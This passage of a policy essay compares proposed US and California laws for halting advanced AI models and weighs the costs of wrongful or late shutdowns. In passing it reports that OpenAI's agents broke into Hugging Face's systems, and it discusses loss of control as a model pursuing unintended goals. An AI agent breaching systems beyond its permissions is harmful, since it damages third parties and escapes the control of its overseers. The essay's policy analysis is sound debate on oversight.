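Two of the newer federal proposals would apply mostly before a model causes harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and neither would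 override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who could act | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer | Whenever it chose to use the required off switch | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | After a covered incident | Introduced in July, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | Proposed, not passed |
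| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | During development and evaluation | Discussion draft |
| California plan | State officials | In an emergency, if the company does not contain it | Recommendations to the legislature |

Requiring approval before release would avoid some of the harm of a sudden shutdown, because no hospital would yet depend on the model. It would not help with a danger that appeared six months after release. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months.

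### Who should decide

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to give the government a defined role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The order that took Fable and Mythos offline in June shows why a statutory process is attractive, since the letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern and set no deadline for a review.

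David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. Compliance costs small companies proportionately more. The Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold addresses much of that objection, because a new competitor would not have to comply until it earned hundreds of millions of dollars.

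A statute can also give too much discretion to whoever applies it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act clearly specifies only who decides. An order could affect one account, one version of Claude or the whole service, and the bill does not specify how certain the secretary must be that an incident took place. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes both the Californian and federal proposals, and adds that the shutdown procedure may still be untested when an emergency occurs.

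Lieu and Moran could reply that a precise list of triggers would soon be out of date, and that a secretary who had to wait for conclusive evidence would often act too late. That is a fair defence of flexible triggers for a short or partial suspension, but a much weaker one for an order that stops every user and has no end date. A law could, for example, let the secretary order a three-day suspension on reasonable suspicion and require a judge to approve any extension.

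Supporters of open-source software worry that shutdown laws would discourage people from building on open models. During the debate on SB 1047, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that a kill switch would have this effect because people would fear losing programs they had downloaded. The bill's final text addressed that specific objection by not requiring developers to delete anyone else's copy. Such a law may still discourage developers from publishing a model's weights, because they must be able to stop the model and know they cannot stop downloaded copies. Operators would then have no downloaded copy to fall back on, which is their best protection against a supplier's shutdown or a foreign government's order.

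Shutdown powers also raise a free-speech objection. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, argued that a model's output is protected information. An official who disliked a chatbot's political answers might describe them as a loss of control. The Kill Switch Act offers some protection, because a loss of control under the Act requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. A developer could testify that it intended the model to answer that way. The protection would depend on whether courts were willing to question the secretary's judgement. The D.C. Circuit, which would review any order, deferred heavily to the Pentagon in the Anthropic case.

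Perez favours placing duties to stop a system at several points, including the infrastructure it runs on. His incident data offer some support, since platforms and cloud providers seldom stopped a harmful system, although they often have the means to. A second party with a duty to act can also help if the developer misses a warning or does not want to lose revenue.

Giving more parties the power to stop a system also raises the chance that one of them stops it by mistake. Suppose four parties can each halt the hospital group's agent, and their errors are unrelated. If each has a 50% chance of missing a real danger, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if each also has a 2% chance of a mistaken halt in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken halt is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%. In practice, the parties may all rely on the same faulty alert, which would reduce the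 extra protection.

Perez's approach works better if each party's duty matches what it can see. The hospital group can cut off the agent's access to patient records as soon as bookings look wrong. AWS knows much less about the bookings, so its duty could be to act within an hour on a verified request from the group, the developer or a regulator, without having to judge whether the agent was safe.

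Opinion polls show that many people are worried about AI, but not whom they would trust with the power to shut it down. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 Politico poll in which six in ten US adults considered the possibility that AI will "someday destroy humanity" at least a moderate risk. Half said that development should be paused. Because "someday" could mean next year or the distant future, concern about that risk does not necessarily imply support for an emergency power now. Wiblin reports that roughly three in four Californians already favoured compulsory safety tests for advanced AI before the incidents of 2026. People could support such testing and still oppose letting the Homeland Security secretary switch off a hospital's software.

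### The cost of each mistake

If officials halt a safe model, its customers would be harmed first. The hospital group would lose its booking agent, staff would work overtime, and some patients would wait longer. The group could not recover much from Anthropic or AWS under their standard terms, and the Kill Switch Act provides no compensation. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps customers. The developer could sue the government, but the Supreme Court's 1958 refusal to compensate the owners of closed gold mines suggests its claim would be weak.

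If officials or developers halt a dangerous model too late, people who never chose to use it often have to pay for the damage. Hugging Face, for example, had to repair its systems after OpenAI's agents broke in. Fines under the Kill Switch Act would go to the government rather than toward such repairs. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers a stronger financial reason to stop a suspicious model early.

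Perez's incidents suggest that failing to stop a harmful system is common. They cannot show whether it is more common than wrongly shutting down a safe one, because a database of AI harms would not normally include a regulator's shutdown of a safe model.

The length of a halt matters as much as the decision to order one. Suppose that shutting down a popular model costs its users $40 million a day, and that leaving it on carries a 5% chance of $2 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a two-day halt that prevented it would be worthwhile at $80 million, but a three-day halt would not be at $120 million. Possible deaths would justify a longer halt, and evidence that the alarm was false would justify ending it at once.

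If officials could remove the danger with a partial measure, such as blocking the model's internet access at a cost of $5 million a day, they could wait almost three weeks for better evidence before the cost reached $100 million. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider partial measures when writing its rules, including switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Switching to an earlier version would help the hospital group most, if that version still worked with its booking system.
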